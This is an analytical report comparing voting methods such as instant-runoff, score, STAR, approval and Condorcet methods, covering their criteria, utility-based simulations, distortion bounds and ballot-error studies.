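| 20 | A only |
| 20 | B only |
| 20 | C only |
| 10 | A, B, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |

Suppose A beats B by 40 to 30, B beats C by 40 to 30, and C beats A by 40 to 30. There is no Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet method must still elect someone. Suppose it elects A. If the 20 people who marked only A now add C as their second choice, C beats B by 50 to 40 and still beats A by 40 to 30. C is now the Condorcet winner and must be elected, so those 20 voters have made A lose by naming a second choice. The election is symmetrical, so the same argument works if the method first elects B or C. If it draws lots, A's chance falls from one in three to zero.

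Any method that would always have elected Begich therefore has to give up later-no-harm. This includes Bristow-Johnson's Bottom Two Runoff and Foley and Maskin's Condorcet voting. In the 100-voter electorate, Bottom Two Runoff elects L if L's supporters mark only L, but elects M if they also mark M second.

Later-no-harm also protects candidates rather than voters, a limit that FairVote's statement does not mention. Suppose two voters prefer A, then B, then C, then D, and the other 100 vote like this:

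| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 30 | B, C |
| 20 | C, D |
| 11 | C, B |
| 39 | D |

If the two voters mark only A, then A is eliminated first and their ballots are exhausted. B is eliminated next, with 30 votes to C's 31, and C beats D by 61 to 39. If they also mark B, then B has 32 votes, C is eliminated instead, and D beats B by 59 to 43. Adding B did A no harm, but it elected the candidate these voters liked least. *Later no harm* argues that a better test would be whether an honest second choice can ever bring the voter a worse result. IRV fails that test, so FairVote's promise to voters depends on how rare such cases are.

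### Protecting the favorite instead

Supporters of scoring care more about a different guarantee, against favorite betrayal, which means placing another candidate above one's true favorite to get a better result. Alex Small's *Geometric construction of voting methods that protect voters' first choices* (2010) formally defines a method as protecting the favorite if no voter ever has to list someone else ahead of their favorite to get a preferred outcome. Listing someone level with the favorite is allowed, though Small also defines a stronger version that rules this out.

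Score voting meets the basic definition. Raising a favorite's score to 5 changes only that candidate's total, so it either leaves the winner the same or elects the favorite. Approval voting meets it for the same reason. Neither method meets the stronger version, because a voter who is desperate to stop C may have to give B a 5 as well, and then the ballot does nothing to help the favorite beat B.

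IRV fails even the basic definition. In the 100-voter electorate, R's supporters get L, their last choice. If five of them put M first instead, the first count is L 37, M 32 and R 31. R is eliminated and M beats L by 63 to 37, so all of R's supporters get their second choice. If they all ranked R first, M would be eliminated before R and the count would never reach their second choices. IRV satisfies later-no-harm by not counting a voter's lower choices until the higher ones are eliminated, and in this election that delay gives some of R's supporters a reason to abandon R.

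STAR offers neither guarantee in full. Giving a favorite the top score can put that candidate in the runoff in place of the voter's second choice, who would have won it, and the favorite may then lose to the voter's last choice. The STAR Voting campaign admits both failures but says the failure to protect the favorite occurs in rare, nearly tied elections that nobody could predict. Wolk and colleagues argue that it is better to measure how often each failure happens, and how much harm it does, than to pass one test and fail the other badly.

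They also write that no deterministic method yet proposed satisfies both criteria with more than two candidates, and the STAR campaign's website calls the two "mutually exclusive". Both statements are too strong, because a ranked method based on "pairwise opposition" satisfies both criteria, as Electowiki's *Minimax Condorcet method* notes. For each candidate, officials find the rival whom the most voters rank higher and count those voters. The candidate with the smallest count wins.

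It is possible to check both claims directly, as long as voters may rank candidates equally:

- **Later-no-harm.** A candidate added at the end of a ballot moves ahead only of those left blank. Only the blank candidates can face more opposition as a result, so nobody already on the ballot loses by it.
- **Protection of the favorite.** Suppose a voter gets W elected by ranking someone above the favorite, F. The voter can move F and W up to share first place with whoever is already there. Opposition to F and W cannot rise, opposition to the others in first place stays the same, and opposition to everyone else cannot fall. The winner is therefore W or F.

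But the method has a serious flaw. Suppose 1,000 people vote only for A and 1,000 only for B. One more voter ranks A and C equal, both above B, and another ranks B and C equal, both above A. A and B each face an opposition of 1,001, while C faces only 1,000 and wins with the support of two voters out of 2,002. So the two guarantees are compatible, but this way of combining them is useless for public elections. The Equal Vote Coalition quotes Emily Dempsey's more careful statement that satisfying both is impossible "without introducing other undesirable qualities".

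### When a majority's favorite loses

Penrose and Richie's other main objection is that a candidate whom most voters like best can lose under scoring. The majority criterion requires that a candidate who is the first choice of more than half the voters win. IRV satisfies it because the count stops as soon as someone has a majority of first choices.

Campaigners have sometimes promised more than this. Bristow-Johnson quotes a claim that IRV would "guarantee that the majority candidate is elected". In Burlington nobody had a majority of first choices, so the criterion did not apply, and Montroll lost under IRV.

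Score voting does not satisfy the majority criterion. Suppose 51 voters give A 5 and B 4, while 49 give B 5 and A 0. Everyone gives a third candidate, C, a 0, so every ballot uses the full scale. A gets 51 × 5 = 255 points and B gets 51 × 4 + 49 × 5 = 449, so B wins even though a majority prefers A.

Much larger majorities can lose in the same way. If a share m of the voters give A 5 and B 4, and the rest give B 5 and A 0, A's average score is 5m and B's is 4m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − m. B wins whenever m is below five-sixths. If 83 out of 100 voters prefer A, B still wins by 417 to 415. Approval voting has no such limit, since 99 voters who prefer A but approve of both candidates can lose to one voter who approves only of B.

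STAR corrects these examples. A and B would both reach the runoff, and A would win it by 51 to 49. To defeat a majority's favorite under STAR, two other candidates must both score higher, as in this election:

| Voters | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 255 | 425 | 424 | 0 |

B and C go to the runoff. The 51 voters who like A best scored the two finalists equally, so their ballots count for neither. B wins by 25 votes to 24.

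The Equal Vote Coalition calls this a rare case. In its reply to FairVote, it says that a majority's favorite can lose only if many voters give that candidate very low scores and the whole electorate, including the majority, gives at least two others high scores. Neither condition is necessary. In the election above, if the 49 other voters had given A 3 points and both B and C 5, A would have 402 points and still finish third, behind two rivals on 449. If A's 51 supporters had instead given B and C only one point each, B would have 272, C 271 and A 255. The case still requires two strong rivals popular with the same minority. That may well be uncommon, but there are no public STAR elections from which to count such cases.

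The better defense is that B may deserve to win. In the two-way contest between A and B, everyone gives B at least 4, while 49 voters give A the lowest possible score. If B wins instead of A, A's supporters get a mayor they scored one point lower, and the other voters get one they scored five points higher. A town choosing a mayor for four years might reasonably prefer the person nearly everyone likes. Penrose and Richie think that electing a majority's favorite is a fundamental democratic principle. The election does not show that they are wrong, only how much a minority can lose under that principle.

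Scoring protects that minority less reliably than this defense suggests. A's 51 supporters can always elect A by giving A the top score and everyone else zero, since the other 49 voters can give a rival at most 245 points. B wins only if enough of the majority score B generously, and Penrose and Richie assume that many would not if they knew it could make A lose.

### Do equal opinions earn equal scores?

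The case for B also assumes that points from different voters measure the same thing. Penrose and Richie imagine two people who feel exactly the same way about Emmanuel Macron. The hard grader gives him 3 out of 5, and the easy grader gives him 5. They connect this problem to YouTube and Netflix replacing five-star ratings with a thumbs up or down. But a thumbs up or down is an approval ballot, so that example supports a shorter scale more than it supports ranking.

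The Equal Vote Coalition replies that voters are offering each candidate an "objective support level" rather than a grade. Renaming the scores does not solve the problem, because two people with the same opinions can still choose to offer different amounts of support.

Only the gaps between scores on a ballot affect the result, so an easy grader who adds a point to every candidate gains nothing. This weakens the Sightline Institute's complaint that one voter's 8 counts for twice as many points as another's 4. A voter who uses only part of the scale does lose influence, which is why STAR's instructions ask voters to use all of it.

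Those instructions settle the top and bottom scores but not the ones in between. In the 100-voter electorate, suppose that the 73 supporters of L and R are harder graders than M's supporters, and give M a 1 where others with the same opinion would give a 2. M's total falls from 281 to 208, and L wins under score voting with 213, although no voter's opinion has changed. STAR still elects M, who reaches the runoff two points ahead of R. In a large election, differences in grading would tend to cancel out if hard and easy graders were spread evenly among the candidates' supporters, but they can skew the result when one candidate's supporters grade differently from another's.

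IRV avoids the problem of uneven graders, since hard and easy graders with the same opinions produce the same ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow had a related reason for using only rankings. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he took the view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". A person's choices, including choices between gambles, can show how strong one of their preferences is relative to another. But multiplying all their utilities by ten would leave every choice the same, so choices alone cannot show that one person cares more than another.

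Arrow was friendlier to scores late in life. In a 2012 interview with the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, he said he was inclined to think that score systems with three or four classes were probably the best, despite his concern about manipulation. STAR uses a longer scale. He also mentioned encouraging studies by the mathematician Michel Balinski in France, but voters in Balinski's method grade candidates in words, and the candidate with the best median grade wins.

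Stretching every ballot to fill the scale is one answer to Arrow's objection. It assumes only that everyone should have the same range of influence, not that everyone cares equally. But scores then depend on who else is running. In the score voting example, A's supporters gave B 4 because they liked B much more than C. If C, who received no points, withdraws, B becomes their last choice, and stretching turns their scores into 5 for A and 0 for B. A then beats B by 255 to 245, though B won when C was running. Voters could avoid this by scoring on a fixed standard, but then hard and easy graders would again differ at both ends of the scale.

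Foley and Maskin argue that how people feel about a third candidate should not matter when the serious choice is between two others. Score voting breaks this rule when voters stretch their scores to fill the scale, but IRV breaks it too, as Palin's effect on Alaska's special election showed.

### How French voters used the scale

French economists have tested score voting, which they call evaluative voting, on real voters. During the first round of the 2012 presidential election, Antoinette Baujard, Herrade Igersheim, Jean-François Laslier and others invited people at several polling places to fill in experimental ballots as well as the official one. More than 2,000 took part.

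*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel, Igersheim and colleagues, 2017) compared four scales: 0 or 1; −1, 0 or 1; 0, 1 or 2; and 0 to 20. The two three-point scales are mathematically equivalent, since they differ only by one point on every score, but voters treated them differently. Negative scores had a symbolic force that affected some candidates more than others. Voters' rankings of the candidates, however, were not inconsistent.

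This supports an argument for ranking that its opponents tend to dismiss. Changing how a ballot labels its scores can change the candidates' relative totals even when the electorate is the same, while the voters' preference order is more stable. The experiment does not show how often such effects would change a winner, or that supporters of rival candidates apply different standards on the same ballot.

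In *Who's favored by evaluative voting?* (2014), Baujard, Igersheim, Lebon and colleagues used the same experiment to study which candidates each system favors. The official two-round system favored "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings, while scoring favored "inclusive" ones, who draw some support from a large part of the electorate. The researchers attributed this partly to voters' freedom to support several candidates and partly to tactical voting under the official system. The result matches what happens to M in the 100-voter electorate, and it is what supporters of scoring want. But the participants knew that their ballots could not elect anyone, so they had no reason to worry that points for a second choice might defeat their favorite.

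## Whether scores elect better winners

In the French experiment, scoring favored inclusive candidates. Whether such candidates make better winners depends on the standard. The usual one in this debate is utility, a number for how satisfied a voter would be if a given candidate won. By that standard, the best winner is the candidate with the highest total utility. Real elections don't record utilities, so researchers simulate electorates, give each voter a utility for each candidate, turn the utilities into ballots, and see whom each method elects.

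### Voter Satisfaction Efficiency

Wolk and colleagues grade the results by Voter Satisfaction Efficiency (VSE), which places a winner on a scale between a random pick and the best candidate:

VSE = (U(winner) − U(random)) / (U(best) − U(random))

Voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) is (U(winner) − U(random)) / (U(best) − U(random)), where U(winner) is the voters' average utility from the candidate who wins, U(best) is their average utility from the candidate who would give them the highest average, and U(random) is the average over all candidates. A method that always elected the best candidate would have a VSE of 100%, and one that did no better than a random pick would have a VSE of 0%. Some older studies report Bayesian regret, the average utility lost by not electing the best candidate. VSE equals 1 − (the method's regret / the regret of a random pick).

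Suppose the scores in the 100-voter electorate are the voters' true utilities. M has 281 points, L has 213 and R has 206, so a random pick would average 233.3. M's VSE is 100%, and L's is (213 − 233.3) / (281 − 233.3), or about −43%. IRV elects L, so in this election it does worse than a random pick would on average.

That verdict depends on how strongly voters feel, which rankings don't record. If the 73 supporters of L and R liked M only one-fifth as much as their favorite, instead of two-fifths, L would be the best candidate. L would also be the best if L's 37 supporters cared more about the election than everyone else, making their utilities 1.62 times as large. Sincere scores would show the first difference but not the second.

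### Electorates built from clusters

Results also depend on how the researcher simulates voters. The simplest model, called impartial culture, gives each voter an independent random utility for each candidate, and it produces too many elections without a Condorcet winner. Another model scatters voters and candidates in a single bell-shaped cloud on a map of political issues and assumes that voters prefer closer candidates. This model produces too few elections without a Condorcet winner.

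Wolk and colleagues simulated 10,000 electorates, each with six candidates and 5,001 voters, on a map where voters form clusters. Their program gives some issues more weight than others, sorts the issues into groups, and clusters the voters separately for each group, so two voters can agree about taxes but disagree about policing. STAR and a Condorcet method called Smith/Minimax had the highest voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) of the methods they tested.

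In an appendix, they reran the comparison with 4,000 elections for each variation, including impartial culture, bell-shaped distributions in two and three dimensions, three, nine or twelve candidates, and polls without error. They report that the results stayed broadly similar and that reducing the electorate to 101 voters made very little difference.

Campaigners usually cite the 2017 simulations of the statistician Jameson Quinn, one of Wolk's co-authors, to show how large the gaps are. According to Equal Vote's *Election Accuracy*, STAR's VSE ranged from just over 91% when many voters were tactical to over 98% when all were honest. Choose-one voting ranged from 71% to 86% and IRV from 80% to 91%, so IRV's best result was about equal to STAR's worst.

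The same page wrongly describes the IRV figures as how often the method "elects the correct winner". A method that always elected a candidate slightly worse than the best would have a VSE near 100% without ever electing the correct winner, and one that usually elected the best candidate could have a low VSE if its few other winners were very bad.

Quinn was vice chair of the Center for Election Science when the 2017 study came out and joined the Equal Vote Coalition's board in 2020. Wolk and colleagues write that Quinn had hoped to find support for a different family of methods, which includes Balinski's median grades, and that the work came before any serious campaign for STAR. So the models were probably not designed to favor STAR.

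IRV's VSE may overstate its real disadvantage, because center squeezes seem to be more common in simulated elections than in real ones. About 9% of the elections in Quinn's 2017 model were center squeezes. In the real American elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied, IRV missed the Condorcet winner only 1.1% of the time. Real primaries, party endorsements and strategic withdrawals reduce the number of candidates before election day, and the simulation includes none of these.

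Mathematica, a research company with no stake in STAR, has also ranked IRV low. Its study, *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* (Zhang, Killewald and colleagues, 2025), simulated more than half a million U.S. Senate elections, using voters modeled on the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. It compared eight methods by how well they resisted spoilers and how often they elected centrist, representative and majority-preferred winners. Choose-one voting and IRV came last on every measure. Condorcet methods did best, with minimal differences among them. Because Condorcet methods also use ranked ballots, these results, like the Alaska and Burlington elections, are evidence against how IRV counts votes and not against ranked ballots.

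### Electorates taken from surveys

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, found much smaller gaps. Their largest source was the Politbarometer, a German opinion survey that asks people to rate politicians. They took 610 surveys from 1977 to 2008 and treated every set of three politicians in a survey as an election, which gave them 126,637 elections. They then checked how often each of 54 methods elected the politician with the highest total rating, assuming that everyone voted sincerely. Some of their results were:

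| Method | Share of elections won by the highest-rated candidate |
|---|---|
| Score voting, ratings as given | 100.00% |
| Score voting, ratings stretched to fill the scale | 95.50% |
| Borda count | 95.42% |
| Approval voting | 95.37% |
| Condorcet winner, or the IRV winner if there is none | 95.16% |
| IRV | 94.45% |
| Choose-one voting | 90.27% |
| First choice on one ballot drawn at random | 51.81% |

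The result in the first row is perfect by definition, because the researchers defined the best candidate as the one with the highest total rating, and score voting elects that candidate. The second row is the fairer test because it matches the sincere ballot that STAR's instructions ask for. Its lead over IRV is 1.05 percentage points, or about one election in 95.

The table also separates differences in how much voters care overall from where each voter places the middle candidate between the other two, which supporters of scoring tend to discuss together. Stretching the ratings removes only the first and lowers score voting's result by 4.5 points, about four-fifths of its lead over IRV. The Borda count ignores the second as well, since it gives the middle candidate half credit on every ballot, and it does only 0.08 points worse than score voting with stretched ratings. On these data, the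 information that a sincere score ballot adds to a ranking changes very little.

The 54 methods did not include STAR, but they did include the Baldwin method, which with three candidates works like STAR except that it picks the finalists by Borda points. Baldwin elected the highest-rated candidate in 95.17% of the elections, and STAR's rate would probably be similar.

Green-Armytage and colleagues also ran the tests on American survey data and on four mathematical models, and found that most methods had very similar results. They prefer the method in the fifth row, which is slightly better than IRV here and just as hard to manipulate.

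A method's rank in a long list can mislead when many methods score almost the same. Equal Vote reports that IRV came 42nd and choose-one voting 50th and last in Warren Smith's simulations from 2000. In the German data, IRV comes 45th of 54 but is only about a point behind the method in second place.

The German data also have weaknesses. Many of the trios combine politicians who would never have run against each other, and a person who gives a politician a high rating may just rate generously. Three is the smallest field in which the methods can differ, and IRV then has only one chance to eliminate the best candidate too early, compared with four in a field of six.

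### How far tactics and voter models move the result

The most favorable numbers for score voting come from Shentrup's *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, a page on Smith's website. The index works like VSE, and each simulated election had five candidates. The first set of simulations used 20 voters with random utilities, and the second used 50 voters with utilities based on two issues.

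| Method and voters | Random utilities | Two issues |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting, honest | 96.71% | 94.66% |
| Borda count, honest | 91.31% | 89.97% |
| Approval voting, honest | 86.30% | 83.53% |
| Score or approval voting, tactical | 78.99% | 77.01% |
| IRV, honest | 78.49% | 76.32% |
| Choose-one voting, honest | 67.63% | 62.29% |

With honest voters, score voting leads IRV by about 18 points in both sets. If score voters exaggerate while IRV voters stay honest, the lead falls to less than one point. The assumption about tactics therefore matters more than the choice between these two methods. Green-Armytage and colleagues argue that a method's efficiency in practice is harder to predict if voters can often gain by voting insincerely.

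Random utilities also help explain why Shentrup's gaps are so much wider than those in the German data. When every utility is an independent random number, no candidate is broadly better than another, and the best one is best only by chance. A method that uses detailed information about each voter's utilities is much better at identifying that candidate. In the German surveys, some politicians were more popular than others, and most methods could identify them.

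In one of the first studies of this kind, Merrill (1984) found that results varied with the model. The Borda count did well, IRV and approval voting gave mixed but generally intermediate results, and choose-one voting did badly.

### Why rankings usually find the same winner

Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, explains mathematically why rankings can do so well. For any two candidates A and B, each voter has a utility gap, which is their utility for A minus their utility for B. A has more total utility than B if the mean gap is positive, and a majority prefers A if the median gap is positive. If the mean and median have the same sign for every pair of candidates, the candidate with the highest total utility is also the Condorcet winner.

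The median and mean of voters' score gaps between two candidates can have different signs. In the earlier example, A lost under score voting despite being the favorite of 51 of the 100 voters. The median voter preferred A by one point, but the mean gap was 1.94 points in B's favor.

Pivato proves that, under several plausible random models, the Condorcet winner rarely differs from the candidate with the highest total utility in large electorates. In one illustration, with seven candidates and 10,000 voters, they are the same candidate at least 97.5% of the time. Pivato also shows that, with three candidates and a symmetric spread of utilities, the Borda winner's total utility approaches the maximum possible as the electorate grows.

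The Borda result assumes that voters with one ranking do not have systematically stronger feelings than voters with another. When that holds, strong and weak preferences average out within each ranking, and collecting scores adds little. Scores are more useful when one group feels more strongly than another, as when a lukewarm majority faces a minority that strongly objects. Supporters of scoring therefore need to show that such elections are common, or that they are worth protecting against even if they are rare.

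Pivato also estimates how large an electorate must be for uneven grading to average out. In one example, 600,000 voters with independent errors have a 99% chance of electing a candidate whose average utility falls short of the best candidate's by at most about 1% of the full range.

### Distortion, or the worst case

Simulations estimate how a method does on average. Theorists also ask how badly it could do if the utilities behind the ballots were as unlucky as possible. The worst case is the method's distortion, a concept that *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection* (2025) traces to work by Procaccia and Rosenschein in 2006. In its utility form, distortion is the largest possible value of

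U(best) / U(winner)

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) explains distortion as a guarantee that, at a value of 2, the winner always provides at least half the welfare of the best candidate. In the 100-voter electorate, M provides a welfare of 281 and L provides 213, so electing L gives a ratio of 1.32. IRV's worst-case ratio can be far higher.

If some voters could care a million times more than others, no method of counting rankings could guarantee anything about how good the winner is. Most recent work therefore uses a restricted version called metric distortion. In this version, voters and candidates are points in a space, and a voter's distance from the winner measures how bad the result is for that voter. Distortion is the winner's total distance from all voters divided by the lowest total for any candidate.

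A two-candidate example shows why a ranking method cannot guarantee a ratio below 3. Candidates A and B stand two miles apart, fifty voters rank A first, and fifty rank B first. Suppose the method elects A. B's supporters might all live where B stands, while A's supporters live almost exactly halfway between the two, slightly closer to A. The total distance to A is about 50 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 150 miles, three times the total distance to B, which is about 50 × 1 = 50 miles. If the method elects B instead, the same ratio arises when A's supporters live where A stands and B's supporters live near the midpoint, slightly closer to B.

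This is the lower limit for any method that uses only rankings and no randomness. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) reviews the work that found methods that reach it. Ranked methods that use randomness can do better. The best one known has a distortion of at most 2.753, and none can get below 2.112.

*Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021) gives bounds for familiar methods. IRV's distortion grows with the number of candidates, nearly as fast as the logarithm of that number but no faster. The Copeland rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most one-on-one contests, has a distortion of at most 5 however many candidates run. By this standard too, IRV is worse than a good Condorcet method, and the gap widens as the number of candidates increases.

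These bounds are for ranked ballots. If voters reported their true distances, score voting would always elect the best candidate and its distortion would be 1. But the example above also applies to score voting when voters stretch their scores. With two candidates, everyone gives 5 to the closer one and 0 to the other, so the totals tie at 250 and the ballots contain no more information than a ranking. Score voting with sincere ballots therefore cannot guarantee a distortion below 3 either. Neither can STAR, even if voters don't stretch their scores, because its runoff counts only which candidate each voter scored higher. If A had 51 supporters in the middle and B had 49 at B's position, A would win the runoff with nearly three times B's total distance.

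Worst-case results are a poor guide to how voting rules usually perform. The Borda count's metric distortion grows in proportion to the number of candidates, much faster than IRV's, yet Borda beat IRV in the German data and in both of Shentrup's sets. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) helps reconcile these findings. It shows that Borda's distortion stops growing with the number of candidates if voters' rankings include enough randomness, because voters then rarely rank the extra candidates in the way the worst case requires.

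### When the best method changes with the problem

*Democracy on Rugged Landscapes* (Nunley, 2026) tests voting as a way of improving laws over many rounds. Its 100 simulated citizens each have 25 fixed personal traits and live under the same 25 laws, each of which is either on or off. How well a citizen does depends on the laws, the traits, and how they interact. A setting called K, which ranges from 1 to 20, controls how many other laws or traits affect each one's contribution to that result. A second setting controls how much a law's effect depends on personal traits.

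In each round, the program picks two laws at random. The citizens vote on the four possible combinations, including the current one, and the winner takes effect. Nunley ran this for 200 to 1,150 rounds, depending on K, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each set of settings.

The best method changed as the interactions became more complex. Score voting led when K was 3 or less. A flattened Borda count, which gives the four options 1, 0.87, 0.68 and 0 points instead of evenly spaced ones, led at low to moderate complexity. The ordinary Borda count led when K was about 8 to 14. STAR led when K was above 15, when laws and traits interacted with themselves about as much as with each other. Approval voting came first when the interactions were all of one kind, but seventh of nine methods across most of the middle range. IRV did not lead in any of these regions.

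Score voting can't have fallen behind the other methods for lack of information from voters, although Nunley reads the result as a sign that harder problems call for methods that draw richer information from them. In this model, score voting adds up the citizens' exact, unstretched utilities, so it picks the option with the highest average in every round, which would give it a VSE of 100% each time. It loses over the long run because it always takes the best immediate step and stops when no change to two laws would raise the average, even if a better set of laws lies further away. Borda and STAR sometimes pass over the best immediate step and end up with a better set of laws.

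This result is useful for a legislature or a club that votes repeatedly on linked rules, but it has little bearing on choosing a mayor. In a second version of the model, which is closer to a mayoral election, five citizens chosen at random stand as candidates with platforms, and the others elect one of them. Score voting came first or close to it in most of the nine settings. Choose-one voting led when voters picked candidates who resembled them and the candidates mostly served their constituents. When candidates served only themselves, no method was consistently ahead. Nunley names as a limitation that every voter in both versions was sincere.

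### What a utility standard takes for granted

All of these tests except Mathematica's judge a winner by adding up satisfaction across voters, which is also how score voting picks a winner. People who doubt, as Arrow did, that one voter's satisfaction can be compared with another's have no reason to accept this standard. Neither do people who think, as Penrose and Richie do, that a majority's favorite should win even when a minority would suffer more. They can accept the results of every simulation and still prefer IRV.

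The standard also assumes that voters know what will satisfy them. Pivato cites psychological research showing that people are often bad at predicting their own happiness, even in simple decisions. A voter's utility for a candidate is a prediction of how satisfied they will be with that candidate's four years in office, so the best candidate in a simulation is the one voters expect to satisfy them most.

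Other measures also rest on assumptions. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (2026) compares ten systems by how close the result comes to the center of the electorate, which assumes that a centrist outcome is good. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption in one of their measures.

STAR and the best Condorcet methods do about equally well by the utility standard. Wolk and colleagues place them together at the top, and in the German data, stretched scores and a good method of counting rankings perform almost the same. IRV does worse than both in nearly every study, by one point in some models and by ten or more in others.

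Zhang and colleagues warn that a winner who trailed in first choices early in the count may face challenges to their legitimacy. This objection applies to STAR, score voting and Condorcet methods. In the 100-voter electorate, M has a VSE of 100% but the fewest first choices of the three candidates.

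## Which ballot voters find easier

Real voters, unlike simulated ones, sometimes misread ballots. Each campaign says its own ballot is the simple one, which could mean that the ballot is easy to mark, that the count is easy to understand, or that it is easy to know how to vote well. The last of these depends on tactics, which this report covers later. Researchers have tested how people mark ballots much more than how well they understand the count.

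### Putting candidates in order or giving them stars

The argument for ranking is that voters only have to put the candidates in order. A voter in the 100-voter electorate who likes L best and M next can mark that order and stop, while a voter with a score ballot must also decide whether M is worth a 2 or a 3. The Equal Vote Coalition itself lists as a drawback of STAR that scoring the candidates in the middle takes some thought.

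Supporters of scoring reply that ranking candidates is harder than it sounds. In *Why I like STAR voting*, the blogger bternarytau (2021) points out that a voter with a score ballot never has to keep every candidate in mind at once. Someone who ranks 20 candidates by repeatedly picking the best one left makes 19 comparisons for first place, 18 for second and so on, or 190 in all. To score them, the voter finds a favorite and a least favorite, which takes at most 37 comparisons, and then places each of the other 18 between those two. The difference is smaller on most American ballots, because filling five ranks from 20 candidates takes only 85 comparisons.

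How hard ranking is also depends on whether voters may stop early, as they can in the United States. Australia requires voters to rank every candidate, and in 2022 a fifth of them faced ten or more, according to Delemazure and Peters. In the 1983 Senate election, voters in New South Wales had to rank 62 candidates, and 11.1% of ballots were invalid. After a reform let voters stop early or choose a party instead, the rate fell to 3.5%.

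Apart from the simulations and psychological research already described, the case for the 0–5 scale is that it is familiar. Wolk and colleagues note that people already know the five-star form from online surveys. bternarytau, who favors STAR, guesses that its designers chose the scale mainly for marketing and thinks six levels are slightly too few.

Familiarity with one format may also mislead voters using the other, because 5 is the best mark on a star ballot and 1 is the best mark on a ranked one. One participant in *Ballot design for proportional representation* (2026), a study by the nonprofit Center for Civic Design, said that ranking felt American because surveys always ask people to answer "from a 1 to a 5, how much you like this," which is a rating. The center also watched 11 people use a cumulative ballot, which gives each voter three votes to distribute. Six of them spread their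 marks across the columns, and those who had just used a ranked ballot were more likely to do so. Some voters in a city that already uses ranked ballots might mark a score ballot the same way.

### Mistakes on the ballot

Ranked and score ballots look alike, with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank or score. Both allow only one mark per row, but a ranked ballot also allows only one per column. Marking two candidates at the same rank is called an overvote. Most American jurisdictions count the ranks above an overvote and treat the ballot as exhausted when they reach it, so an overvote in first place voids the whole ballot.

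Maloy and Ward (2021), in *The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error*, tested ranked and graded ballots in the same experiment. In the ten days before the primaries of March 3, 2020, they asked more than 6,000 online respondents in four states to vote for president among candidates from different parties. Each respondent received, at random, a choose-one ballot, a ranked ballot or a ballot with grades from 0 to 4, listing six or eight candidates. As on paper, respondents could mark their ballots incorrectly. Maloy and Ward called a ballot mismarked if it broke any instruction, and void if nothing on it could be counted. A university chair and the Electoral Reform Research Group, which the think tank New America sponsors, funded the study.

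Their regressions adjust for age, sex, education, income, race and state, and compare each new ballot with the choose-one ballot. Converted into odds, the results are:

| Ballot | Odds of at least one mistake, relative to choose-one | Odds of a void ballot, relative to choose-one |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 2.4 times | 0.89 times (no clear difference) |
| Graded | 1.4 times | 0.78 times (weak evidence of a difference) |

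People made more mistakes on both new ballots, and the increase was larger for ranking. But these mistakes rarely invalidated their votes. Any overvote invalidates a choose-one ballot, while a voter who ranks two candidates second still has a valid first choice.

Some of the trouble with ranking may have come from a limit on the number of ranks. The survey software offered only six ranks, even when the list had eight names. With eight names, the predicted share of mismarked ballots was about 11 percentage points higher for ranking than for choose-one. Maloy and Ward suspect that some people gave the sixth rank to every candidate they disliked. Many American cities also cap the ranks, so the problem is realistic, but offering more ranks would reduce it.

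FairVote reported the experiment under the headline *Ranked Choice Voting Reduces Ballot Errors and Inequities, New Study Shows*. The headline overstates the journal article's findings. Ranking made mistakes more likely and made no clear difference to how often ballots were void. The article also does not show that ranking reduced inequities. Asian respondents were somewhat more likely to cast void ranked ballots, and Black respondents were more likely to mismark ranked ballots in ways that did not void them.

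The experiment has two limits as a test of scoring. Maloy and Ward counted a graded ballot as void if it gave every candidate the same grade, which score voting allows, so the graded ballot may do slightly better than the table shows. But a score ballot shows few mistakes partly because nearly any pattern of marks is valid. Voters who think that 1 means first choice, and give their favorite a 1 and a rival a 5, cast valid ballots for the wrong candidate. Maloy and Ward did not try to measure these "wrong" votes, as they call them, so the low error rate doesn't prove that graded ballots recorded what voters meant.

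### What happens in real elections

Without public score elections to study, field researchers mostly compare IRV with the choose-one ballot. Many use the residual vote, which adds blank ballots to spoiled ones. Maloy and Ward's review of this work finds no consistent rise in the United States:

- In San Francisco, the first IRV elections, from 2004 to 2006, had slightly lower residual rates than earlier choose-one elections. A later study by Francis Neely and Jason McDaniel (2015) found that overvotes varied widely under both systems, with no clear advantage for either.
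- In Minneapolis the rates stayed about the same after the city adopted IRV in 2009.
- In Maine's two congressional districts, the rate was 3.6% and 3.5% in 2016 and fell to 2.3% and 2.1% in 2018, the first year of IRV. Maloy and Ward attribute most of the fall to the presidential race in 2016, when many people voted for president and left the rest of the ballot blank.

The clearest increase in rejected ballots was in Scotland, where the rate rose from 0.8% to 1.8% when local council elections switched to ranked ballots in 2007, but those elections also switched from one seat per district to several. In Ireland, where voters have ranked candidates for a century, the rate is about 1%.

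Wolk and colleagues write that studies suggest IRV may produce more spoiled ballots, citing Neely and McDaniel. According to Maloy and Ward's summary, that study doesn't support a general increase. But the Equal Vote Coalition quotes the study's finding that precincts with more African American residents consistently had more overvoted, voided ballots, and that this was often true of precincts with more Latino, elderly or poorer residents. Studies of choose-one ballots also find higher rates of ballots with no valid vote in a contest in precincts with more Black residents or fewer high school graduates, though some of those voters leave contests blank on purpose.

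Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley examined more than three million ranked ballots from four jurisdictions. In passages the Equal Vote Coalition quotes, they report that 4.8% of voters in a typical ranked race mismarked their ballots, and that votes in ranked races were nearly ten times as likely to be rejected for an improper mark as votes in other races. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Deficiencies in recent research on ranked choice voting ballot error rates* accuses this study of "false equivalence" and criticizes a New York City study for lacking suitable control cases. It argues that relatively few ranked ballots contain an error, that officials reject even fewer, and that most ballots with errors still count as the voter intended.

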